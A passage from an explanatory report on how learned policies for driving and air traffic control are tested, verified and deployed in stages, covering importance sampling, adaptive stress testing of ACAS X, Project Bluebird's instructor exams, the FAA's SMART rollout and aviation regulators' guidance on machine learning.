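Another way to control the weights is to change the probabilities only at the few steps that matter. Every other step keeps its natural probabilities and has a weight of exactly 1. Feng, Sun and colleagues did this for self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, and to drive normally the rest of the time.

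Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because crashes are rare, a problem known as the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning removes the steps in which no crash is near and connects the rest, so it learns only from decisions that could have affected the result. In a simpler trial, where the only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The dense method learned the task, while the ordinary method made no progress.

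To estimate the crash rate, Feng and colleagues used a reward that penalises crashes with large weights. Maximising the number of crashes would have suited this purpose poorly, because it could produce very unequal weights. When the surrounding vehicles learned from their own latest behaviour, crashes became more frequent during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low. The researchers avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

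In their basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway:

| | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a crash, before weighting | 1 in 6.3 million | 1 in 312 |
| Runs needed to estimate the rate to within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

The trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common, but it cut the number of runs needed by a factor of about 2,100. With equal weights, around 9,000 runs would have been enough, so the uneven weights multiplied the work by about ten. The estimate also agreed with a check of 234 million runs in natural traffic. This check was feasible because the runs were short and took little compute. For a failure a thousand times rarer, the same check would take hundreds of billions of runs, so engineers would have to trust the method without it.

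Later work applied these ideas to whole towns. *TeraSim* (2025) uses dense reinforcement learning to adjust how often different hazards appear, and reports that this makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a simulated copy of a test track with junctions and roundabouts. At each critical moment, their program altered only the vehicle most likely to cause a crash. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

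That test took about 3,500 laps and 936 hours on cloud servers, or about 16 minutes a lap. A complete driving system is slow to simulate, so a test can take weeks even when sampling keeps the number of runs small. The laps also exposed bugs that nobody was looking for. In one, Autoware planned a way around a vehicle that had edged into a small roundabout, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. The developers fixed the bug after Liu and colleagues reported it.

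### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers fixing a policy may care more about how it fails than how often. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) developed the method for collision avoidance and tried it on prototypes of ACAS X.

The method treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem. At each step, the learner picks a seed for the simulator's random number generator, and the seed determines the sensor errors and how the pilots and aircraft behave. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the reward at each step is the logarithm of that step's probability, and a run must end in a near mid-air collision to count as a success. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the successful run with the highest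 total reward is the most likely path to a near mid-air collision. The learner doesn't need information about how the simulator or the policy works.

Suppose one path to a near collision requires a 1-in-1,000 pilot response and a 1-in-100 wind error. Its total reward is ln(1/1,000) + ln(1/100), or about −11.5. Another path requires four 1-in-50 events, for a total of about −15.6. The search ranks the first path higher because it is about 60 times as likely.

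But this doesn't show how often the policy fails. The likelier path has a probability of one in 100,000. If there were also a million other paths to failure, each with a probability of one in a billion, their combined probability would be one in 1,000, or 100 times as high. The search would still return only the likeliest path, and fixing it would barely change the failure rate.

Lee and colleagues searched encounters involving two or three aircraft and gave the results to the ACAS X developers while they could still change the design. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but TCAS did not. This comparison is useful because a replacement can be safer on average and still be worse in some situations. The same comparison would also suit a learned policy after retraining, when engineers need to know what the new version does worse than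 the old one.

### Errors that more runs cannot remove

All of these methods assume that the simulator's probabilities are correct. Suppose 1% of real pilots respond slowly enough to contribute to the four-condition accident, but only 0.1% of simulated pilots do. The true probability of the accident is one in 10 million, but the simulated probability is one in 100 million. Importance sampling doesn't correct this error, because the P in every weight is the simulator's probability, and more runs only make the engineers more confident in the wrong estimate.

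If the simulator never produces a behaviour, that behaviour's P is zero. Any failure that depends on it gets a weight of zero, and adaptive stress testing can't find the failure because no seed leads to it. Speed makes this simulation gap easier to overlook because the margin of error looks so small.

Driving researchers can correct some of these errors with crash records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain that a simulator can reproduce ordinary driving well and still have the wrong crash rate. They therefore add human error by making each simulated driver occasionally overlook one of the six nearest vehicles. They compare how often each type of crash occurs in the simulation and in the records, multiply the probability of each driver error by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and repeat until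 the frequencies match.

After this tuning, simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match is weaker evidence that the simulator is realistic than Liu and colleagues take it to be, because they had adjusted the simulator to match crash records. It also doesn't show how human drivers would react to an automated car, which may brake or hesitate where a person wouldn't. Air traffic has far too few collisions to sort by type, so researchers would have to tune their simulators to near misses and losses of separation instead.

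A policy may learn to rely on errors in the simulator that trained it, and testing it in that simulator won't reveal this, however many runs are added. A separately built simulator can expose such errors unless it shares them, as it would if both teams took a wrong assumption from the same manual.

Importance sampling does let engineers find out which errors would matter without new runs. To see what happens if slow pilots are ten times as common, they can multiply the weight of each failure that involved a slow pilot by ten and add up the weights again. (The weights of runs with faster pilots fall slightly.) In the four-condition example, the estimate rises tenfold, so the engineers would know to collect more data on slow pilots. If it had hardly changed, they could have spent their time on something else.

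### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification tries to prove that a system can never do a certain thing, instead of running it many times. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody would have thought to test.

Engineers have applied verification tools to neural networks that approximate the large ACAS X tables using much less memory. Such a network could give a bad answer between the points where engineers tested it. Katz and colleagues give the example of using a verification tool to check that the network always gives an upward advisory when both aircraft are flying level and the intruder is below.

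A toy network shows how this can cover infinitely many cases. Let h be the aircraft's height above the intruder, between 100 and 1,000 feet, and suppose the network's score for climbing minus its score for descending is

20 + max(0, h) − 0.5 × max(0, h − 400).

Below 400 feet this equals 20 + h, which is at least 120. From 400 feet up it equals 220 + 0.5h, which is at least 420. These two short calculations prove that the network selects climbing at every height, because the difference is positive in both ranges. Many real networks consist of pieces like these, but each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Verification tools have to rule out most of them without checking each one.

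Lee and colleagues describe this problem of scale as the main weakness of formal verification. To make a proof feasible, engineers often simplify the model or check only part of the system. With some methods, they also can't tell from a failed proof whether the property is false or merely hard to prove.

Even a successful proof about a network covers only the advisory it gives. An upward advisory can be correct and still come too late, and the pilot may not follow it. Other researchers have formally modeled whole encounters, but their proofs rest on assumptions about how the aircraft move and respond. A policy for a whole sector would be harder still to verify, because it has many more inputs and someone would first have to define a correct instruction for every situation.

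### Ninety minutes with an instructor

Air traffic controllers learn from other controllers what a correct instruction is, and Project Bluebird tests its AI agents in much the same way. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called Machine Basic Training, which is adapted from the five-month course for new NATS trainees. That course follows requirements set by the UK regulator.

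Deciding what to test took a year of workshops with controllers and instructors. The trial covers safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. It leaves out human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake. It also leaves out radio communication, because agents send instructions through software. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises of increasing difficulty, set in an invented sector called Medway. Like trainees, they don't see the exam exercises until the test.

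In the exam, the agent controls traffic in three 30-minute simulations while an instructor watches. After each one, the instructor writes a report and grades every skill on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in every skill to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and a small, isolated error may not matter, but a repeated one probably will.

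Two agents have taken the exam. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to plan each aircraft's path. The assessors' decisions were:

| Agent and date | Skills judged satisfactory | Skills judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
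| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The instructors' comments helped the developers improve Hawk. In January, Hawk missed the agreed exit level for three aircraft and seemed to plan only for the short term. The developers changed it to spot conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. In August, every aircraft left the sector at its agreed level.

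Neither agent learned its policy from records or in a simulator, so the results are evidence about the exam but not about either kind of training. The exam should work for learned policies too, because instructors judge only what an agent does. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes a plan to use the exam for Agent Mallard, with an added criterion for whether the agent's instructions are logical and use standard phrases.

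Carvell and colleagues argue that air traffic control needs this kind of test because good controlling is hard to express in numbers. They think generated scenarios have worked well in driving research but can't replace an instructor's judgement. They also blame the slow progress of automation on researchers who simplify the task to suit their methods and so measure success at a different task.

The safety grades are their best evidence. Neither Falcon nor Hawk let two aircraft lose separation, so a program that only counted such losses would have given both agents full marks. But the assessor found several situations in which Falcon hadn't ensured separation, and the comments on Hawk included one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Controllers learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart whatever the wind or the pilots did, even if they could give no further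 instructions.

That shows the count was the wrong measure, but a program might still be able to apply the right one. A computer can check whether aircraft would stay apart if they received no further instructions, and the Bluebird twin already calculates indicators of this kind. Driving researchers have also automated some judgements of style. Liu and colleagues used a program to test Autoware on 14 driving skills, and Autoware passed six. In one of those six, it avoided every collision with vehicles cutting in, but the program detected overreactions in 81% of cases. Carvell and colleagues plan to turn the instructors' feedback into numerical measures. Instructors may therefore be most valuable for working out what to measure, and a computer could then do much of the measuring.

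Instructors also disagree with one another. In a separate trial, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour runs, some by agents and some by trainees. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They agreed clearly more than they would by chance, and about as much on agents as on trainees, but one instructor's grade is still a rough measure.

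An exam this short also provides little evidence about rare failures. Even if an agent handled all three runs perfectly, its failure rate could still be as high as 63% per run, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 perfect runs, or 150 hours of watching. Lowering it to one in 10 million would take 15 million hours. Running the simulator faster wouldn't help, because an instructor has to follow the traffic at close to normal speed. It would make more sense for a program to search millions of runs and pass the most worrying ones to instructors, although the instructors would still see only what the simulator can produce.

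### Where the time went with ACAS X

ACAS X is the best available test of how much time simulation saves, because it went all the way from research papers to an international standard. The dates below come mostly from Katz and colleagues and the documents they cite:

| Date | Type of work | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Design | A report proposes Markov decision processes for collision alerts |
| 2009 | Design | The FAA begins the programme |
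| 2010–2012 | Design and simulation | Researchers publish the main papers on the computed policy |
| 2013 | Simulation | Researchers describe the tuning of the policy, which took 15 months |
| December 2013 | Flight tests | The team presents its proof-of-concept flights to the standards committee |
| March 2017 | Flight tests | The committee receives the final report on nine months of flights in normal operations |
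| By September 2019 | Standard-setting | The standard is in place and has its first amendment |
| September 2022 | Standard-setting | EUROCONTROL reports on its validation of a further change |

The FAA's programme took about a decade to produce the standard, and calculating the table took only minutes of that time. The six rounds of tuning averaged about two and a half months each, including expert reviews and redesign as well as simulation, so faster simulation could have shortened only part of each round. Katz and colleagues do mention the burden of repeating the simulations after each change, and engineers have since used approximate models to avoid some of it.

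The flight tests were much smaller than the simulations. In two series of developmental flights, the team flew 279 scripted encounters, all on paths that kept the aircraft safely apart. That was too few to show that collisions were rare. The team instead used the flights to check and correct the simulation tools and to get pilots' opinions of the alerts. The flights also revealed several performance problems.

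Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months across the United States in ordinary, unscripted traffic. The flights revealed problems that years of simulation had not, and led to changes in the logic for traffic warnings and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

Standard-setting overlapped with the rest of the work. The design team regularly reported its simulation results to committees that included regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions, and others in the industry often ran their own evaluations. The committees had to agree before they could publish the standard. Much of the evidence they discussed came from simulation, but they couldn't use simulation alone to decide how many unnecessary alerts pilots should accept in return for a lower risk of collision.

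TCAS, a rough comparison, also took about a decade, with far less computing power. Engineers published a safety study in December 1983, a trial with airlines produced its final report in 1989, and broad deployment began in the mid-1990s. TCAS was the first system of its kind and had to wait for new transponders, so its developers faced delays that the ACAS X team did not. Even so, the comparison is no evidence that billions of simulated hours got ACAS X approved any faster. The simulations seem to have improved the policy more than they shortened the schedule. In 2025, large airliners still had to carry TCAS, and Katz and colleagues expect it to stay in service long after the introduction of ACAS X.

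## What live trials can show and what regulators require

Ordinary airline flights exposed faults in ACAS X that years of simulation had missed. Live operation can therefore supply evidence that neither records nor simulators contain. An operator can start collecting it before trusting a new policy, as long as the policy can affect the aircraft only through people. Staged deployment therefore starts a system in shadow mode, then lets it give advice, and only later gives it authority to act.

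### From shadow mode to authority

In shadow mode, a system runs on live data but nobody acts on its outputs. A program records them alongside the controllers' decisions. The outputs can't endanger anyone, so an operator can run the system over a whole country for months. Practical faults, such as radar data that arrive late, show up quickly.

Disagreements between a policy and controllers take time to interpret, because some will be mistakes by the policy and others will be solutions as good as the controller's or better. Suppose a policy makes 100,000 decisions in a month and differs from the controller in 2% of them. If an expert needs five minutes for each of those 2,000 cases, reviewing them all takes about 170 hours.

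Shadow mode can't show what would happen if aircraft followed the policy's instructions, because they always follow the controller's. In the earlier example, two aircraft are 40 and 43 miles from the point where their paths cross. Suppose the controller turns the northbound aircraft immediately, while the policy would have waited two minutes. At the next radar update, the policy receives the position of an aircraft that is already turning, and correctly gives no instruction. The log records one disagreement followed by agreement, but not whether the policy would have turned the aircraft two minutes later. The policy's errors also can't build on one another in shadow mode the way they do when a copied policy drifts.

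Developers can partly fill this gap by loading each disagreement into a simulator and running both decisions. The Bluebird twin has a live traffic feed, so it could in principle do this within minutes. The results would still depend on how the simulator models what happens next.

At the advice stage, people see the outputs and decide whether to use them. Operators can measure real delays and fuel use, and see how staff respond. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer catches 90% of those, so one harmful recommendation in every 10,000 issued gets through. If the reviewer checks less carefully after months of nearly perfect advice and catches only half, the rate rises fivefold to one in 2,000, even though the tool hasn't changed.

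An operator can measure how often reviewers miss harmful recommendations by planting some in simulator exercises. If reviewers caught 30 out of 30, the operator could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 10%. Adding reviewers may help less than expected. Three independent reviewers who each catch 90% would together miss one harmful recommendation in 1,000, but if the later two assume that the first has checked, the three could miss almost one in ten.

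Review also takes time. A person has hours to look for problems in advice about tomorrow's schedule, but may have less than a minute to check advice to turn an aircraft. A controller can hardly review that advice without working out the answer independently, and a controller who has to do that gains little from the advice.

Once a policy has authority, its instructions take effect unless a person stops them. An operator can grant authority in stages, starting, for example, with level changes in one quiet sector at night. A clean record at the advice stage only partly supports this step, because it covers only the recommendations that reviewers accepted. If reviewers declined 20 recommendations out of 200, a policy with authority would carry out those 20 as well, and they are the ones most likely to cause harm. Before removing the reviewers, the operator needs to know what they declined and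 why.

### SMART around Washington

The FAA's traffic planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is at the advice stage. Bedford (2026), who heads the FAA, told senators in May that the agency has traditionally responded to capacity shortages as they occur and now needs to manage traffic strategically. When a senator complained that airlines bundle flights just before and after the hour, Bedford agreed that the present way of managing traffic is chaotic (Senate Commerce Committee transcript, 2026).

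SMART uses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints to predict where traffic will exceed capacity, according to the FAA's June contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The aim is to adjust schedules and routes before aircraft depart. Daleo, a writer for *FLYING* magazine, reports that planning runs from six months to a few hours before a flight.

The FAA began using SMART on September 21, 2026, in what it called a limited mode, for traffic at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. On November 10 it announced the expansion to all 22 of the country's en route centers, which control traffic between airports. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's Command Center in Virginia. The Command Center passes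 them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. By November 10, the FAA said, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights and saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each.

The trial was small, with 180 flights rerouted at an average of 3.6 a day. Reagan National, one of the three airports, averaged about 800 airline operations a day in the period that the NTSB examined after the 2025 collision. The rerouted flights would be less than half a percent of the traffic at that airport alone.

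### The FAA's case and the lawmakers' case

The FAA justifies starting this way by saying that SMART can't act on its own. FAA staff review every recommendation, local managers can decline, and the tool cannot take control of an aircraft, according to the launch announcement as reported in Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*. Controllers remain responsible for separation. E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* reports that two of the three companies that worked on early versions also said SMART would not make controllers' second-by-second decisions. In NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026), retired controller Dave Riley also played down the danger for this reason. He expects the tool to help a little but not to ease the shortage of controllers.

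This is a good answer to the fear that a bad output will directly cause a collision, because several people would have to miss the error and a controller would then have to miss the resulting conflict. It is less convincing about workload. Planning decisions affect how many aircraft reach a sector at once, and the FAA wants SMART to make use of airspace that is now empty. Moving flights there gives more work to the controllers responsible for it. Henderson and colleagues also found in London that workload forecasts tend to be too low when a sector is busiest. Three reviewers looking at the same low forecast might all approve the same mistake.

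Twenty-five members of Congress asked the FAA on October 9 to pause SMART. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they complained that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They asked whether the FAA had completed a signed Safety Risk Management Document, whether it had formally decided that SMART was ready for service, and whether it had skipped or shortened any steps to meet the launch date. They also asked which AI models SMART uses, how the FAA checked their accuracy, and how the tool performs in severe weather or with degraded data. Several sources had told them that frontline staff heard about the launch only days beforehand, or not at all.

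They also asked the questions that matter most at the advice stage: whether traffic specialists can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records which recommendations staff accept and decline. *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) adds the question of who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident.

The FAA replied in an email, which Airways cites, that it was still testing SMART, training employees and assessing the program. The controllers' union told NPR that it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing the tool. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on October 2 that Rep. Don Beyer of Virginia said a conversation with Bedford had eased some worries. But a week later, Beyer signed the letter asking for a pause.

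The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it nationwide. Ninety days from the launch would be December 20, but the FAA announced the expansion on day 50. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that 24 House Democrats wrote again on November 24. They said they had still received no substantive information proving that the FAA had validated the system properly, and raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. They asked for a reply by November 30. House Democrats had also requested an audit in October. As of early December, neither a reply nor an audit report seems to be public.

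The lawmakers overstate the danger in places. Their October letter calls air traffic control decisions literally a matter of life and death and recalls the 2025 collision, but SMART plans schedules and routes and has no part in separating a helicopter from an airliner. The lack of published tests also doesn't show that none were done. Their criticism of the evaluation is stronger. Nobody outside the FAA can tell whether SMART passed its 90-day test, because the agency moved to expand the system before the 90 days were up and had not given the test's criteria to those who asked for them.

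### The ground stop on November 13

Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Radar data and communications with aircraft had become unreliable while more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and at least 827 flights had to divert. It was the first nationwide ground stop since January 2023, so people asked about the new AI tool.

The same evening, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy ruled out SMART as the cause of the ground stop. He said SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track and manage aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in old telecommunications equipment. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who said a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. The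 FAA has since repeated that SMART played no part, saying it doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

Duffy spoke before investigators had established the underlying cause, and the finding comes from the FAA itself. The finding is still convincing because it rests on how the systems connect. A bad recommendation from SMART could put too many aircraft in a sector, but it couldn't overload a router that SMART doesn't use. The timing is also less suspicious than it seems, since another telecommunications failure disrupted flights in the Northeast on the day SMART launched. That failure began with a blown circuit in Philadelphia, and the backup line turned out to be cut.

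Because the ground stop was not connected to SMART, it also provides no evidence that SMART's advice is good. But the FAA could have learned from it how well the tool predicts traffic when its data are unreliable and hundreds of flights have just diverted. The lawmakers had asked about exactly those conditions.

### What is known about SMART's training

The FAA has not published how the companies trained SMART, which would otherwise be a useful case for comparing records with simulation. Bedford gave the most specific public account in May. According to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026), he said that the FAA had challenged three vendors (Thales, Palantir and Air Space Intelligence) to use machine learning to design and manage trajectories, and that all three had built digital twins of American airspace. In June, the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence under a 12-year, $875 million contract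 that also covers other traffic management software.

A company could use such a twin to train a policy, to test one trained on records, or only to show managers what a recommendation would do. Bedford's remark fits all three uses. The roughly 200 data streams that Ryan mentions are inputs to the running system and don't identify the training data. SMART is therefore evidence about how an operator can introduce a tool, but it doesn't support either kind of training over the other.

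Air Space Intelligence does have a track record with airlines. Its earlier tool, Flyways, suggests routes to dispatchers at Alaska Airlines. Rose reports that the airline credits it with saving tens of thousands of flying hours and about a million gallons of fuel a year. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because even 20,000 hours would mean only 50 gallons for each hour saved, compared with about 480 in the FAA's figures for SMART. An airliner burns far more than 50 gallons an hour, so the airline's figures probably measure different things, or one of them is wrong. They also come from advising one airline's dispatchers, who don't have to balance the traffic of every airline in a region.

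### What 180 reroutes can show

The FAA's figures for the 180 reroutes cover only time and fuel, not safety events such as a loss of separation in an overloaded sector. Even if no reroute caused such an event, by the rule of three the chance of one could still be as high as 3/180, or about 1.7% per reroute, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 1,000 reroutes would cause about 17 safety events.

The true limit may be higher, because reroutes come in groups. A line of thunderstorms can affect dozens of flights at once, and if the forecast is wrong for one of them, it is probably wrong for the rest. If the 180 reroutes came from 20 spells of bad weather, and all the flights in each spell shared the same risk, the trial would be closer to 20 independent tests, and the limit would be about 14% per spell.

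Showing that fewer than one in a million reroutes leads to a safety event would take 3 million reroutes without one. At 3.6 reroutes a day, that is about 2,300 years. If each of the 22 centers rerouted as many flights as the Washington trial did, it would still take about a century. Someone would also have to recognise that a reroute had contributed to an event. A flight rerouted over Ohio might add to the workload of a controller who overlooks a conflict between two other aircraft 40 minutes later, and the incident report might never mention the reroute.

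A live trial can provide much more data on workload, because sectors come close to their limits far more often than aircraft lose separation. A trial affecting ten sectors for 16 hours a day would cover 8,000 sector-hours in 50 days. If traffic exceeded the planned limit in 5% of them, there would be 400 overloads, enough to measure the overload rate to within about 10%. The FAA could compare this rate with the rate on similar days without SMART and treat an increase as an early warning. A decrease wouldn't prove that collisions had become less likely.

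A trial of this size can best measure delay and fuel use. If the time saved per flight has a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the average over 180 flights has a standard error of 15/√180, or about 1.1 minutes. An average saving of 10 minutes would then have a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 minutes.

That margin covers only random variation. It assumes that someone knows how long each flight would have taken on its original route, which can't be observed because every flight is flown only once. Renkhoff had the same difficulty estimating the effect of Swedish controllers' instructions. If analysts compare the actual flight with a forecast for the original route, any bias in the forecast becomes part of the estimated saving. People also chose these flights because a better route seemed to be available, so the average saving can't be applied to flights in general. A rerouted flight may also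 take a slot or airspace that another flight would have used, in which case the other flight's delay offsets part of the saving.

Random assignment would solve most of this. Managers could approve a group of recommendations as safe, then use half of them, chosen by lot, and leave the other flights on their original routes. Suppose delays have a standard deviation of 40 minutes and the true saving is 10 minutes. The number of flights needed in each half, for an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5% significance level, is

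n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (40/10)² ≈ 251.

That is about 500 recommendations in total. The Washington trial would have needed 140 days to produce them, but 22 centers at the same rate would need about a week. To measure the effect on other flights, the FAA could randomly assign whole days or whole regions, which would take longer because there are fewer days than flights. For a planning tool, such an experiment requires few resources and is much more informative than an average saving.

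### What regulators ask of the training

The US government's testing rules for its own AI apply however the system was trained. The lawmakers pointed out in October that White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 treats AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact with an independent review, and train the people who operate them. The FAA could argue that SMART is not high-impact because it only gives advice, and the lawmakers asked for any such decision in writing.

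Aviation regulators and standards bodies have looked more closely at how developers train a system, and four documents matter most. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has issued a concept paper with guidance for machine learning and has proposed rules based on it. The FAA has a roadmap for AI safety assurance. Engineers from industry and government have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE.

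| Document | Form and date | Learning it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Guidance, March 2024 | Supervised and unsupervised, frozen before use |
| EASA rule proposal | Proposal of November 2025, open for comment until February 2026 | Data-driven systems that assist people or work with them |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, first version 2024 | Frozen systems first, systems that keep learning later |
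| ARP6983/ED-324 | Industry standard, still in draft in 2025 | Supervised, frozen before use |

EASA sorts systems by how much they do. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems act largely independently. The 2024 concept paper covers only the first two levels. A planning aid like SMART would probably count as Level 1 in Europe. A policy that suggests turns to a controller could also be Level 1, while one that issues them under supervision would be Level 2. A policy that separates aircraft without supervision would be Level 3 and would need further guidance.

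Under the concept paper, a developer first defines the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The developer then has to show that the data are complete (they cover the whole domain) and representative (they resemble what the system will meet in use). Training data and test data have to stay separate. After training, the developer tests the model on data it hasn't learned from, then tests it again after converting it to run on the final equipment, because the conversion can change its behaviour.

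Completeness and representativeness conflict for critical events. Recorded operations are representative, at least of the period they come from, but not complete. Adding simulated emergencies fills the gaps but makes the data less like real traffic. A developer can reasonably train on records with extra simulated emergencies, then test on data that keeps the natural proportions and separately on emergencies alone. Any simulated examples need evidence to justify them, which the Bluebird team has begun to assemble for its twin. A developer who trains only on records doesn't need that evidence but has to account for the gaps, perhaps by narrowing the domain so that the system hands over to a controller when a radio fails.

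### Supervised learning has the easiest route

For approval, whether a system uses supervised or reinforcement learning matters more than whether it was trained on records or in simulation, a distinction these documents don't make. Workload forecasting and copying controllers both use supervised learning, where each example comes with a correct answer, so a developer can follow the European guidance with few changes. The 2024 concept paper leaves reinforcement learning for later.

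That guidance excludes some systems that learn entirely from records. NASA's runway tool never practises in a simulator, but it falls outside the scope because it learns by offline reinforcement learning, whereas a policy that simply copies past runway choices is covered. The word "offline" adds to the confusion because regulators use it for any system whose training ends before it enters service, including a policy trained in a simulator for 50,000 hours and then frozen.

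A supervised network can also learn from calculated answers, as the networks that approximate the ACAS X tables do. Their training data come from a model of encounters, but engineers can compare a network with the table at every point in the table. This makes completeness easier to show than it would be with recorded traffic. The table itself still has to be validated, and the ACAS X team did that with simulations and flights.

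Developers might be tempted to use the same method with any simulator-trained policy, by training a second network to copy it and presenting the copy as supervised learning. This would satisfy the definition without showing that the policy is safe, because even a perfect copy would keep the original's flaws, such as a failure to account for slow pilots.

The easier approval route for supervised learning makes sense as a starting point, because engineers know more about how to test a prediction against a correct answer. But this doesn't mean that policies copied from controllers are safer. A controller's recorded choice counts as correct only by convention, and a policy can match those choices 95% of the time while making its worst mistakes in the remaining 5%. If approval becomes much easier for copying than for practice in a simulator, developers may choose copying even for tasks where practice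 would work better.

The FAA's roadmap is less specific about methods. It is a plan for developing assurance and sets no requirements for training data. The FAA wants to begin with uses where a failure would do little harm and apply what it learns to more demanding ones. That approach suits planning tools, however developers train them, and it makes live experience part of the case for moving to more demanding uses. The value of that experience depends on what the operator measures. A thousand uneventful reroutes would support wider use of a planning tool, but they would be almost no evidence about a policy for separating aircraft, which makes different decisions in much less time.

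### Learning after deployment

In its roadmap, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. Assurance for learned AI can resemble existing practice because operators use the same version that engineers tested. A system that changes every night would also need assurance every night. EASA's 2024 guidance and the drafts of ARP6983/ED-324 both start with frozen models.

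Freezing a policy keeps the evidence about it valid. Suppose a policy handles 2 million flight hours a year without a serious failure. After ten years with the same version, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.15 per million hours. If the operator retrains it every three months, each version gets only 500,000 hours, and the upper limit for the current version is 6 per million hours, 40 times as high. Running the programme for more years would not lower that limit unless the operator could show that evidence about the old versions also applies to the new one.

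A frozen policy becomes outdated as airlines buy aircraft that climb differently and authorities redraw sectors and routes. A policy trained on last year's sectors could send aircraft toward an exit point that no longer exists. Operators therefore need to monitor whether live traffic still resembles the training data and whether the policy's predictions are getting worse, and they need a rule for when to withdraw the policy.

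Retraining in steps is a reasonable compromise. The operator collects data, trains a new version away from live traffic, and runs it in shadow mode next to the version in service. If the two differ in one decision in 1,000, then 100,000 decisions yield about 100 differences for experts to examine, and the old version's record still provides some evidence about the rest. Simulation-first training has an advantage when routes change, because developers can simulate the new airspace and train for it in advance. Developers who rely on records have to wait for traffic to fly the new routes, and meanwhile controllers work without the policy's help or with an outdated version of it.

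Once a tool is in service, it also affects the records its successor will learn from. If managers accept most of SMART's recommendations, future traffic data will contain many routes it suggested. A new version trained to copy those decisions would partly copy the old version, including any errors the reviewers missed, and would match the records more closely without giving better advice. Operators can prevent this only if they log which decisions began as recommendations and what the managers would have done without them, which is hard to determine once the managers have seen the advice.
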